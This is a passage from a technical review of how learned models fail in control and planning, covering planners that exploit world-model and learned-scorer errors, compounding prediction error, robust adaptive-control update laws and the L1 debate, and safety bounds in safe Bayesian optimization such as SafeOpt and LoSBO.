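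Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost at most 8%. The effect would not show up in many benchmarks because they let the agent replan from new observations. On Wall, the standard benchmark stops each search after ten rounds, just before the plans start to get worse, and the agent succeeds 88% of the time by its second plan.

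Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, found a similar pattern in a planner that improves its actions by gradient descent. They executed its plans from 720 saved states in a simulated maze. They measured error as the squared distance, in the model's own features, between the image reached and the planner's current subgoal. The first 10 gradient steps reduced the real error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, but the gap between real and predicted error had grown from 8.6 to 16.7.

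The same model was still useful for ranking plans that nobody had optimized against it. Given eight recorded action sequences, it picked the best one 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Given eight plans from the gradient search, it picked the best one 12% of the time, no better than chance. Much as with Anderson's plants, the model's usefulness depended on the source of the actions.

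Some researchers have argued that planners that sample actions are safer than planners that follow gradients. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) found that on the PointMaze task, the gap between model and simulator grew under gradient planning but hardly at all under the cross-entropy method, which samples actions. Tian and colleagues' results narrow that conclusion, because with DINO-WM the cross-entropy method lost none of its PointMaze problems but half of its Wall problems.

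*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tests a gradient-based planner on two simulated navigation tasks. When the planner started from a sampled plan, it had slightly fewer safety violations than sampling planners that used 128 times as many samples, though the difference was not significant. Without the sampled start, it was much less safe. So the type of search probably matters less than whether it can reach a serious error in the model. The planner can also certify that a plan meets its safety constraints, but the certificate holds only in the learned model.

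Planners exploit errors in learned goals as well as in learned dynamics. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) describes simulated robot tasks where a model trained on preference labels scored the plans. Searching harder lowered the true return on every task but one. With a perfect scorer, searching harder maintained or improved the return on every task but one, so the learned scorer caused most of the decline.

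*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that better training cannot remove the problem entirely. It defines a model as exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. If the available policies can vary continuously, every model is exploitable unless its ranking of all policies matches the real one or it gives them all the same score. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions. Because the definition counts even a tiny reversal as exploitation, the result does not imply that every planner will fail badly.

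*Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that samples actions around those of an existing policy, much as Anderson and Gevers limit controller changes. This reduces the exploitation of model errors but doesn't eliminate it. When Tian and colleagues limited actions to the range in the training data, the share of lost problems on the Wall task fell from 52% to 37%. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, it stayed at 16% because the planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

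Their own remedy was a small network that infers the actions from the predicted states and penalizes plans whose actions don't match. It raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%. But it produced no significant gain for planners that rarely lost problems, and in one such case success fell from 67% to 52%.

Another option is to retrain the model on the observed results of the planner's actions, but the evidence conflicts on whether this helps. Agrawal and colleagues found that it left gradient planning no better on two of three tasks. Training the model on small perturbations chosen to increase its error worked better, raising success on the Wall task from 80% to 96%. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by contrast, retraining helped a simulated arm whose world model had predicted that a cube would stick to the gripper even when the grasp missed. Retraining the models on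 the planner's failures and then retraining the planner raised success on the harder tasks from 66.6% to 84.8% with one model and from 83.4% to 88.6% with another. However, retraining is another round of identification and redesign, and the new planner can exploit any remaining errors. The paper does not establish when that happens.

### Errors that grow over a long plan

To look several steps ahead, a planner feeds each predicted state back into the model as the next input. Each prediction therefore starts from the errors of the ones before it. If every step adds an error of at most *e*, and the model multiplies an existing error by at most *L*, the error after *n* steps is at most

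*e*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*^(*n*−1)).

With *e* = 0.01 and 50 steps, the formula gives 0.1 if *L* is 0.9, 0.5 if *L* is 1 and 11.6 if *L* is 1.1. Small errors keep growing unless the system settles by itself, in which case they fade. The formula is also valid only if *e* holds at every state in the plan, including unusual states that the planner chose because the model overrated them.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns this into a limit on how far ahead it is safe to plan. Let *δ* be the largest difference between the modeled and true probabilities of any outcome of any action, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. Suppose a designer can tolerate the model ranking two choices in the wrong order when their rewards differ by at most 1, the most a single step can earn, both in the model and in reality. The planner can then safely look about 1 + 1/√*δ* steps ahead. Planning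 10 steps ahead allows a *δ* of about 1.2%, but planning 100 steps ahead allows only about 0.01%.

That limit is for the worst case, and often most errors do no harm. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a policy that had scored 21 at the video game Pong in its world model in a version of the game where the screen sometimes went black. The score fell to 15. By replacing individual steps with the world model's version and replaying the game, they found that only two of the 15 blackouts had caused the loss, though an average prediction error would have given all 15 equal weight. One of the two led to a lost point more than 60 steps later.

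Shorter plans limit the growth of errors, but they can leave out moves that only help later. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026), a simulated robot arm planned five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought it closest to a target. The simulator itself served as the model, so the predictions were perfect, but success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target was twenty steps away instead of five. A useful first move, such as positioning the gripper before a grasp, can take the arm further from its target, so an arm planning only five steps ahead may not choose it.

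Using a learned model to reach distant goals, the arm succeeded 23% of the time when it planned only once. Replanning from new observations raised this to 30%, and planning all the way to the goal raised it to 47%, despite the accumulated error. Giving the planner a series of nearby targets from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%, the best result, but this requires an expert who can already do the task.

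## Robust adaptive control: the repairs and what they require

In the 1980s, control theorists published several changes to the update law that keep the adjusted parameters from drifting without limit. *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues, 2010) describes the basic idea as limiting the gain of the adaptation loop and removing its integral action. Each change requires some knowledge of the plant or the disturbances that the 1980 theorems did not require, and most of the changes reduce accuracy somewhat.

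### Five changes to the update law

The small plant from the first section is enough to compare the repairs. Its deviation *x* obeys d*x*/d*t* = *θx* + *u*, with *θ* = 2. The controller applies *u* = −(*θ̂* + 1)*x*, where *θ̂* is its estimate of *θ*, and the original law raises *θ̂* at the rate *x*². Any estimate above 1 makes *x* shrink. Under a constant push of 1, the estimate drifts past 15 after about 1,000 seconds and past 140 after a million.

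Each run below starts with *x* = 1 and *θ̂* = 0.

| Change | Rate of *θ̂* | Final values, no push | Final values, push of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *x*² | *x* = 0, *θ̂* = 2.41 | *θ̂* grows without limit |
| Dead zone | *x*² if \|*x*\| > 0.2, otherwise 0 | *x* = 0, *θ̂* = 2.40 | *x* = 0.20, *θ̂* = 6.0 |
| Normalization | *x*²/(1 + *x*²) | *x* = 0, *θ̂* = 2.30 | *θ̂* grows without limit |
| Leakage | *x*² − 0.1*θ̂* | *x* = 0.32, *θ̂* = 1 | *x* = 0.54, *θ̂* = 2.87 |
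| Error-weighted leakage | *x*² − 0.1\|*x*\|*θ̂* | *x* = 0, *θ̂* = 2.21 | *x* = 0.37, *θ̂* = 3.70 |
| Projection | *x*², but *θ̂* stops at 5 | *x* = 0, *θ̂* = 2.41 | *x* = 0.25, *θ̂* = 5 |

A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is below a threshold. Gaudio and colleagues set this threshold slightly above an upper bound on the disturbance, so the designer has to know such a bound. In Rohrs's plant, a threshold of 0.02 would stop the drift caused by a mains hum of amplitude 0.01, but a threshold of 0.005 would not. If the threshold is too high, the controller leaves errors that it could have removed. Ydstie adds that an adaptive loop can keep wandering chaotically near its target, and that a dead zone stops this.

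A fixed threshold is less useful against unmodeled dynamics, because the error they cause grows with the signals. Normalization divides the update by a measure of signal size, such as 1 + *μφ*², where *φ* is the signal that multiplies the error. Suppose the unmodeled dynamics add an error of at most 5% of the signal size. After division by that size, the error is at most 0.05 however large the signals become, and a dead zone or leakage can handle it, provided the designer knows the percentage.

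Normalization limits the effective adaptation gain, though it does not stop drift by itself. In the MIT rule example, doubling the command from 1 to 2 made the loop unstable. Dividing the update by 1 + *yₘ*² would have kept it stable at every constant command. Normalization also slows learning when the signals are large. If the small plant starts at *x* = 10, the deviation peaks at 16.5 with normalization and 10.05 without it. But the estimate ends at 3.4 with normalization instead of 11, and the weaker feedback is safer if the model omits fast dynamics.

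Leakage, also called σ-modification, was introduced by Ioannou and Kokotovic in 1984. It subtracts a term proportional to the parameter estimate from the update law. This stops the drift without requiring a known bound on the disturbance, but the term also acts when there is no disturbance. In the run without a push, it pulls the estimate from the correct value of 2 down to 1. At 1, the feedback only just balances the plant's growth, and the estimate stays there only because a deviation of 0.32 persists.

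A smaller leak reduces this error but allows more drift. With a coefficient of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the final deviation is 0.03 without the push, but with the push the estimate climbs to 10.7. The weaker leak can also cause bursts. From the same starting point, *x* decays while the estimate is near 2.4. The estimate then leaks for about 35 minutes, falling well below 1, and *x* suddenly grows to 0.71. With some measurement noise, the bursts would come sooner and be smaller. If the designer has a good prior guess of the parameter, the law can make the estimate leak toward that guess instead of zero.

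Narendra and Annaswamy's e-modification, from 1987, multiplies the leak by the size of the error, so the leak fades as the error shrinks. Without a push, *x* goes to zero and the estimate stays at 2.2. But even a small push keeps the leak going. A constant push of 0.01 eventually lowers the estimate to 1.09 and leaves a deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.008 if the estimate had stayed at 2.2.

Projection stops the parameters at the edge of a set chosen in advance and leaves the adaptation law unchanged inside it. The set must contain a good setting and exclude the dangerous ones. In Anderson's bursting example, where noise moved two equal estimates toward zero, stopping them at 0.1 would have capped the feedback gain at 19 and prevented the burst. For controllers that first estimate a model, Ydstie argues that a controller must be able to robustly stabilize every model in the set. In 2010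 he thought very few practical systems, if any, ensured this.

Machine learning engineers use similar methods. Gaudio and colleagues match leakage to the penalty on squared weights, the dead zone to early stopping, and projection to projected gradient descent.

### Projection on Rohrs's plant

Hussain and colleagues worked out how to choose the projection limit for a first-order plant with unmodeled dynamics. Their controller fixes the command gain at its ideal value, which requires the designer to know how strongly the plant responds to its input.

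The limit on the feedback gain must be large enough to include the ideal gain for every plant pole *a* in a known range. It must also be small enough that the real loop, including its unmodeled dynamics, is stable with the gain frozen at the limit. The theorem covers all unmodeled dynamics that meet this second requirement for every pole in the range, subject to a technical condition on how the adaptive law slows changes in the gain near the limit.

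If the unmodeled part is a second-order lag with natural frequency *ω* and damping ratio *ζ*, and the plant's input gain is *b*, the limit must be below

[*a* + (2*ζω* − *a*)(1 − 2*ζa*/*ω*)]/*b*.

For Rohrs's plant, with *a* = −1, *b* = 2, *ζ* = 0.99 and *ω* = 15.1, the formula gives 17.03, which is the stability threshold from the counterexample. Hussain and colleagues capped the gain at 16.7, and their law starts to slow its growth at 15.

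The proof that the signals stay bounded holds for any initial output. If the error is large, the update law quickly drives the gain to its limit. With the gain at its limit, the loop is almost identical to the frozen loop, which is stable, so the signals shrink. The gain can move away from the limit only when the error is no larger than the reference model's peak output. The cycle may then repeat, but the error never exceeds a fixed bound.

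That bound is too large to be useful to an engineer. With the command 0.3 + 2 sin 8*t*, the error in simulation stayed below 1, but the formulas in the proof give a bound of more than a billion. A bounded system can also behave poorly. With a constant command of 10, the simulated gain kept leaving its limit and returning to it about every eight seconds, indefinitely.

A designer who does not know *ζ* and *ω* needs a cautious estimate of the limit. A limit of 16.7, for example, would give no protection on the slower variant of Rohrs's plant, where the threshold is about 4.4. The theorem's premise also implies that a fixed controller with its gain set at the limit stabilizes every plant the theorem covers, so adaptation can improve tracking on these plants but is not needed for stability.

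### NASA's optimal control modification

At NASA, Nguyen used a leak weighted by the square of the signal. For Rohrs's controller, the update laws become

d*k_y*/d*t* = −*g*(*ey* + *νy*²*k_y*),

d*k_r*/d*t* = −*g*(*er* + *νr*²*k_r*),

where *ν* sets the strength of the leak. If adaptation is very fast, both brackets stay close to zero. Then *k_y y* and *k_r r* each equal −*e*/*ν*, and the controller's output is

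*u* = 2(*yₘ* − *y*)/*ν*.

This is a fixed linear controller with a feedback gain of 2/*ν*, so an engineer can calculate its margins by standard methods. On Rohrs's plant, the loop is stable if *ν* exceeds 0.117, which keeps the gain below the earlier threshold of about 17. A *ν* of 0.426 gives a phase margin of 45 degrees, but the output then reaches only 90% of a constant command.

Nguyen presents the direct calculation of *ν* as an advantage over the σ- and e-modifications, whose settings designers find by trial and error. But he calculates *ν* from the full equations of Rohrs's plant, including the poles that the model omits. A designer with only a rough description of those poles would have to choose a larger *ν* and accept worse tracking.

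Nguyen also compared the methods on an unstable first-order plant whose output should have settled at 1, using a leak setting of 0.2 for each. The output settled at 1.5 with the optimal control modification and 1.28 with the σ-modification. With the e-modification it came within 0.2% of the target, but the loop oscillated at a frequency that changed with the command. The optimal control modification tolerated delays of up to 0.28 seconds, while a delay of 0.002 seconds destabilized the unmodified controller. He concludes that robust adaptive control in general gives up exact tracking to become robust.

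### From zero error to bounded error

The original theorems had no tolerance for a wrong model. Xargay and colleagues cite a proof by Georgiou and others that a conventional adaptive controller has no margin at all in the gap metric, a relative of the ν-gap. An arbitrarily small change in the plant, by that measure, can destabilize it. The robust theorems of the 1980s and later have a different form:

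*If the plant is within a known distance of model class M, and the disturbances are bounded, then every signal stays bounded.*

Adding leakage to the first-order Lyapunov proof shows why the conclusion changed. Let *d* be a disturbance in the error equation, and subtract *gσk₁* and *gσk₂* from the two update laws. With *δ₁* and *δ₂* again the distances from the ideal settings *K₁* and *K₂*, the calculation gives

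d*V*/d*t* ≤ −½*aₘe*² − ½|*b*|*σ*(*δ₁*² + *δ₂*²) + *d*²/2*aₘ* + ½|*b*|*σ*(*K₁*² + *K₂*²).

The new negative terms in *δ₁* and *δ₂* make *V* fall whenever the error or the mismatch is large, which stops the drift. But the last term remains even when *d* is zero, so *V* may stop falling near the target, and the proof no longer implies that the error goes to zero.

With unmodeled dynamics, *d* depends on the plant's input, which contains the product of the gain *k₁* and the output *y*. The contribution of *d* to d*V*/d*t* can then grow as the cube of the signals or faster, while the negative terms grow only as the square. The argument therefore fails for large starting errors, and the theorem covers only a limited set of starting conditions. Designers can often remove this restriction by normalizing the update or by bounding the gain with projection.

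Theorists are still trying to recover some of the lost accuracy. A 2025 book, *Robust adaptive control*, combines a dead zone with nonlinear damping, which strengthens the feedback as the deviation grows. The aim is to reject disturbances without the steady error that leakage causes.

### How much error recent theorems tolerate

The small gain theorem is a common way to calculate how much model error a controller can tolerate. It treats the model error as a second system in a loop with the controlled plant, and guarantees stability if the product of their gains is less than 1. If the controlled plant can amplify disturbances a thousandfold, the model error must be less than 0.1% of the signals for the guarantee to hold. The worst-case amplification under adaptive control grows exponentially with the number of states, so the guaranteed tolerance soon becomes negligible as states are added.

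Chen and colleagues avoid the small gain theorem by analyzing the model error directly. The tolerance of their probing algorithm shrinks much more slowly and is still about 1% at 70 states. This tolerance does not depend on how large the plant's coefficients may be, although the designer has to supply a bound on them. The designer does not have to specify the size of the disturbances. The algorithm starts with a guess at their size and, if the states grow more than that guess allows, identifies the plant again with a larger guess.

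Some plants can tolerate only small model errors under any controller. In another example, one state doubles at every step, and the controller can influence it only through a coupling of strength *ε* from a second state. If the model is off by *ε*, the coupling may not exist, in which case no controller could stop the doubling. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a tolerance above *ε*.

In October 2026, Li (2026), in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, extended this kind of result to nonlinear models, including neural networks. At each step, the controller fits the model to all past data by least squares, then chooses the input for which the model predicts the desired output. The model error may be up to a fraction *δ* of the size of recent signals, plus a constant of the same size. If *δ* is below a threshold *δ₀*, the average squared signal stays finite. The average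 squared tracking error also ends within a constant times

*δ*^(4/(*d* + 2))

of the noise variance, which is the best that any controller can achieve. Here *d* is the number of parameters. The proof does not require persistent excitation or correct parameter estimates. However, it limits only averages, so it does not rule out rare large excursions.

The proof still assumes that the plant meets a minimum-phase condition and that the parameters lie in a known, bounded set. Li shows what can happen without such a set, using a model with a narrow bump whose position is the only parameter. The controller is supposed to hold the output at zero. At each step, the estimator places the bump at the current output, where there is no earlier data. This estimate fits all past measurements exactly but predicts the next output wrongly, and the output keeps doubling, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the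 bump's position could not exceed 10, the output would reach 16, beyond the bump's range, and the next input would bring it back to zero.

The guarantee is very weak for neural networks because they have so many parameters. Halving the residual error bound requires a model eight times as accurate with 10 parameters, and about 10⁷⁵ times as accurate with 1,000. The formula for *δ₀* also contains a constant raised to the power −(*d* + 2)/4. If that constant were 10, a model with 10 parameters could tolerate an error of at most 0.1%, and one with 1,000 at most about 10⁻²⁵⁰. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real controller may tolerate far more error.

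Li notes that a deeper or wider network may approximate the plant better, which reduces *δ*, but can also respond more sharply to changes in its parameters, which reduces *δ₀*. Switching to a more accurate network could therefore, in principle, lose the guarantee, though Li leaves the size of this effect to future research. The controller must also find a nearly global minimum of the least-squares error at every step, and Li lists doing this efficiently as an open problem.

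### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

Naira Hovakimyan, Chengyu Cao and their colleagues took a different approach, called L1 adaptive control. It combines a very fast estimator with a low-pass filter, which removes fast variations from the control signal before it reaches the plant. Their *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (2011) advertises "guaranteed robustness with fast adaptation". According to the University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, the filter separates adaptation from robustness, so the designer can make adaptation as fast as the computer allows while the delay that the loop tolerates stays above a positive limit.

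Xargay and colleagues argued that the older modifications weakened adaptation and gave designers no way to predict transient behaviour. To test L1 control, they recreated Rohrs's counterexample on a small drone with a commercial autopilot. Lena Valavani, who had worked on the original counterexample, was a co-author. They added unmodeled dynamics to the drone's measured turn rate, and in another test simulated a jammed aileron. They used a conventional adaptive controller to check that the setup reproduced Rohrs's instability, and some of the older modifications restored stability. The L1 controller kept the loop stable and its performance predictable in simulation and flight. The Illinois page also describes flights of a scaled-down NASA transport aircraft, in which one set of L1 parameters kept the aircraft under control beyond the stall.

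Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014) reached the opposite conclusion in *L1-Adaptive Control*. They found that, for a simple plant with fully measured states, adding the filter to a standard adaptive controller worsened the bounds on performance and stability margin. They also warned that very high adaptation gains can cause numerical instability and make the controller less robust to unmodeled dynamics. Another critical paper, *What is L1 adaptive control*, calls comparisons that favour the method misleading and notes that filters are not new in adaptive control.

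The most direct criticism is a short proof by Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *L1–“Adaptive” Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control*. The small plant d*x*/d*t* = *θx* + *u* is enough to follow it. With a filter of bandwidth *k*, the L1 controller obeys

d*u*/d*t* = −*k*[*u* + (*θ̂* + 1)*x*].

By the plant's own equation, *u* + *θx* equals d*x*/d*t*. Substituting this gives

d*u*/d*t* = −*k*(d*x*/d*t* + *x*) − *k*(*θ̂* − *θ*)*x*.

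Without the last term, this is an ordinary PI controller, which responds to the deviation and its accumulated total, with settings that depend only on *k*. Ortega and Panteley prove that if the signals stay bounded, the last term goes to zero, so the L1 controller becomes the PI controller. They also prove that if the PI controller cannot stabilize the plant, the L1 controller cannot either. In this example the PI controller needs a *k* greater than *θ*, so a filter with *k* = 3 would fail on a plant with *θ* = 5, however fast the estimator was. The original adaptive law works for every *θ* in the ideal case.

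Supporters accept part of the comparison. The Illinois page derives an L1 controller from a PI controller by feeding the integrator a prediction error and filtering the output. It argues that the integrator's gain can then be very high, which lets the controller compensate for rapid changes. The page also acknowledges that choosing the best filter is an open problem, and that the stability condition can be hard to check when the controller measures only the output.

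For linear plants with constant parameters and measured states, Ortega and Panteley's proof settles where the stability comes from. The successful flights are consistent with the proof, because a well-chosen PI controller can be robust. They are good evidence that the complete controller works, but isolating the benefit of adaptation would require flying the equivalent PI controller through the same tests. The case for L1 control is stronger when the plant changes quickly. Even then, a faster estimator should shrink the last term and bring the controller closer to a fixed PI controller, much as fast adaptation turned NASA's modification into a fixed linear controller.

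## Safe learning with Gaussian processes: when the error bound is wrong

The robust theorems of adaptive control require the designer to state in advance how far the plant may lie from the model class. A learning method that estimated its own error would remove much of that burden. Gaussian process regression, a standard method in statistics and machine learning, seems to do this, because it gives each prediction an uncertainty that is small near the data and large far from them. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers in which engineers tuned real hardware with Bayesian optimization, a search method that usually uses such a model to choose the next experiment. In the safe version of the method, the uncertainty also determines which experiments the machine may run.

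### Predictions with error bars

Suppose an engineer is tuning one controller setting, *x*. Each trial runs the machine and produces a score *f*(*x*). So far there has been one trial, in which the setting 0 scored exactly 1. To predict other scores, the engineer chooses a kernel, a function that specifies how closely the scores at two settings are related. A popular choice is the squared exponential kernel,

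*k*(*x*, *x′*) = *e*^(−(*x* − *x′*)²/2*ℓ*²),

where the length scale *ℓ* is roughly the distance over which scores stay similar. With *ℓ* = 1 and this single measurement, the prediction *μ* and the uncertainty *σ* are

*μ*(*x*) = *e*^(−*x*²/2),  *σ*(*x*) = √(1 − *e*^(−*x*²)).

| Setting | Predicted score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.99 |

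Far from the data, both numbers return to the values the engineer assumed at the start, here 0 and 1. With more measurements, the formulas keep the same form but use matrices.

The formula for *σ* does not contain the score. If the trial had scored 50 instead of 1, every uncertainty in the table would be unchanged. With a fixed kernel, *σ* depends only on where the learner has measured, so it cannot reveal that the kernel was badly chosen.

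To turn *σ* into a guarantee, theorists multiply it by a factor *β* and prove that, with a probability such as 99%,

|*f*(*x*) − *μ*(*x*)| ≤ *β* · *σ*(*x*)

at every setting and after every trial.

### The SafeOpt rule

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses this bound to decide what to try. The engineer sets a minimum acceptable score *h* and supplies at least one setting known to be safe. In a version popular in robotics, the algorithm then tries only settings whose worst case, *μ* − *βσ*, is at least *h*. (The original version also uses a limit on the slope of *f*.) It picks the most uncertain permitted setting that could either be the best or enlarge the safe region. Each trial reduces the uncertainty nearby, so the safe region can grow.

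In the example, let the threshold be 0. If *β* is 2, the algorithm may move up to 0.47 from the tested setting. If *β* is 10, it may move only 0.10. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend the value

*β* = *B* + (*R*/√*λ*) · √(2 ln(det(*I* + *M*/*λ*)/*δ*)).

Here *R* describes how large the measurement noise can be, *λ* is the noise variance that the regression assumes, *M* is the matrix of kernel values between the settings tried so far, and *δ* is the accepted probability of failure. Given *R*, which engineers can often estimate, the learner can compute the second term. It cannot compute the first term, *B*, which is an upper bound on a property of *f* called its norm.

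### What the norm measures

Every kernel defines a space of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The members of this space are weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different points, and the limits of such sums. The guarantee requires *f* to belong to this space with a norm of at most *B*. According to *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026), a smaller norm means the function is smoother or more compatible with the kernel. The bound *B* also limits the function's size and, for the squared exponential kernel, limits its slope to *B*/*ℓ*.

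With a norm of 10 and a length scale of 1, the score could therefore fall from 1 to 0 within about 0.1, which is as far as the algorithm may move when *β* is 10. With *β* = 2, the algorithm might try the setting 0.47 on the same function, where the score could be as low as −3.6 even though the function fits the measurement perfectly and lies in the right space.

Although a small norm implies a gentle slope, a gently sloping function can still have a large norm, because the squared exponential kernel penalizes fast variation extremely heavily. Suppose *ℓ* is 1 and the score has a ripple of height 0.01 that repeats every 1.26 units. Over a long range of settings, the ripple adds as much to the norm as a very slow wave of height 5. If the ripple repeats twice as often, it adds as much as a slow wave of height 700 million. An engineer would have trouble detecting such a ripple, much as slow tests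 of Rohrs's plant would have missed its fast poles.

The norm also depends on the kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norms of simple functions on the interval from −1 to 1 under three Matérn kernels, which assume different degrees of smoothness. The norm of sin 2π*x* is 4.5, 21 or 65, depending on the kernel. The norm of the V-shaped function |*x*|, whose slope never exceeds 1, is 1.5 under the least smooth kernel and infinite under the other two.

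Fiedler and colleagues surveyed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, including one as a generalized energy that penalizes high frequencies. They found none that converts realistic engineering knowledge into a number for *B*. Measurements alone cannot supply *B* either, because they give only a lower bound on the norm. The simplest function through the single score of 1 has a norm of 1, but functions with norms of 10 or 1,000 also pass through it.

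### How often the usual shortcuts fail

As far as Fiedler and colleagues could tell, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretical *β* with a heuristic, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. The bound has to hold for a machine's one fixed *f* at all settings together. The 95% probability that makes 2 seem natural doesn't ensure this, because it is roughly the chance that a random function drawn from the Gaussian process itself would lie within two *σ* of the prediction at any one setting.

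They first tested the bound alone. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With *β* = 2 and the correct kernel, the function left its error band at one or more points in 27% of cases. The rate varied so much between functions that a minority must have accounted for most of the failures.

They then ran SafeOpt on 100 such functions, 10,000 times each, with 20 trials per run. They set each threshold slightly below the function's average, so that part of the range was unsafe. In the table, performance is how far the algorithm's final choice scored above the threshold, as a share of the gap between the threshold and the best possible score.

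| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, *β* = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, *B* = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, *B* = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, *B* = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

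With *B* set to a quarter of its true value, the failure rate averaged 0.86% across functions, below the 1% target, but on the worst function it was 13 times the target. The theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately. This matters to an engineer with only one machine, because that machine's failure rate depends on a single function.

The correct *B* eliminated unsafe trials, but in almost a third of the runs the algorithm could not certify any new setting. Doubling *B* more than doubled that share. An engineer who picks a very large *B* to be cautious may therefore get an algorithm that never learns. *B* also has no familiar meaning, so it is hard to know what counts as very large.

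A wrong kernel can cause failures even when *B* is right. When the assumed length scale was four times the true one, roughly one run in ten included an unsafe trial. (The paper reports 12.6% for all runs and 9.4% for the worst function, which cannot both be correct.) Using a squared exponential kernel on functions from a rougher Matérn space made little difference to performance as long as the length scale was right. Engineers often refit the length scale during the search, but theorists have only begun to develop guarantees for that.

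The experiments used artificial functions and do not show how often real machines would fail. Engineers have used SafeOpt and related algorithms successfully on quadrotors, a particle accelerator and deep brain stimulation. Fiedler and his co-authors take these successes as evidence that the algorithms behave cautiously in practice, which is weaker than the hard safety constraint in the theorem.

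### LoSBO: a bound on the slope instead

Their alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. If a trial at *x* produced the measured score *y*, LoSBO treats another setting *x′* as safe when

*y* − *E* − *L* · |*x* − *x′*| ≥ *h*,

where *E* is the largest possible measurement error and *L* is the steepest possible slope of *f*. In the running example, if *L* is 2 and *E* is 0.1, the measured score of 1 allows moves of up to 0.45. The proof takes one line. The true score at *x* is at least *y* − *E*, and it can fall by at most *L* per unit of distance. The result is certain if the premises hold, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee allows a small probability of failure.

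LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which of the safe settings to try, but an error in the model can only waste trials, so the engineer can adjust *β* and the kernel freely. In the experiments, LoSBO had no unsafe trials and found better settings than SafeOpt did when given the correct *B*, although both algorithms used the same slope bound.

The comparison favors LoSBO in one respect, because the researchers obtained *L* by evaluating each true function on a fine grid and adding 10% to the steepest slope. A real engineer can't do this, and learning the slope from trials would require trials that are already known to be safe. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving *L* from physics or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge the assumption case by case. Stenger and colleagues, who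 include two of LoSBO's inventors, acknowledge that finding such a bound is not trivial.

The small plant from the first section shows how this can go wrong in control. The plant is d*x*/d*t* = 2*x* + *u* with feedback *u* = −*cx*, and an engineer is tuning *c*. Starting from a deviation of 1, the total squared deviation over time is 1/(2(*c* − 2)), and the engineer accepts anything up to 2. At *c* = 3 the total is 0.5 and changes by 0.5 per unit of *c*. At *c* = 2.25 it reaches the limit of 2 and changes by 8 per unit. An engineer who measured the slope near 3 and set *L* to 0.5 would let LoSBO try values of *c* down to 0, although the loop is unstable below 2. Performance often changes fastest near a stability limit, so slopes measured far from the limit can be much too low.

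LoSBO also needs a safe starting point and a true limit on the noise. If *E* is exactly that limit, a safe setting near the threshold can still produce a reading below the threshold and trigger a needless emergency stop, so the researchers doubled *E* in their tests. LoSBO has no equivalent of SafeOpt's theorem that the search eventually finds the best safely reachable setting. The researchers suspect that LoSBO explores badly in some unusual cases, though none appeared in their experiments.

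Still, *L* is a better premise than *B* for most engineers, because it has physical units, specialists can debate its value, and it doesn't depend on a choice of kernel.

### Estimating the norm from samples

Other researchers have tried to calculate *B*. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) do this during the search. After each trial, their algorithm generates many random functions that agree with the data so far, computes their norms and chooses a value of *B* near the top of the list. They prove that this value is probably high enough, and they test the method in physics simulators and on a real inverted pendulum.

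The proof's formula requires only 64 random functions for 99% confidence that *B* is high enough with a probability of at least 90%. But the proof assumes that the true norm is an independent draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The designer chooses how to generate those functions, including the range of their random weights, and a wider range generally means larger norms. The method therefore replaces a guess about *B* with a guess about which functions are typical. If the plant has a ripple that the generator rarely produces, the estimate of *B* can be too low.

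Wenzel and his co-authors use a stronger theory to estimate the norm of *f*. They find the smallest-norm function in the space that matches exact values of *f* on a grid, and compute its norm. As the grid gets finer, this norm rises towards the norm of *f*. For Matérn-type kernels, theorems describe how fast the remaining gap shrinks, so an algorithm can fit a curve to the rising values and extrapolate. A second algorithm estimates an upper bound on the norm of *f*.

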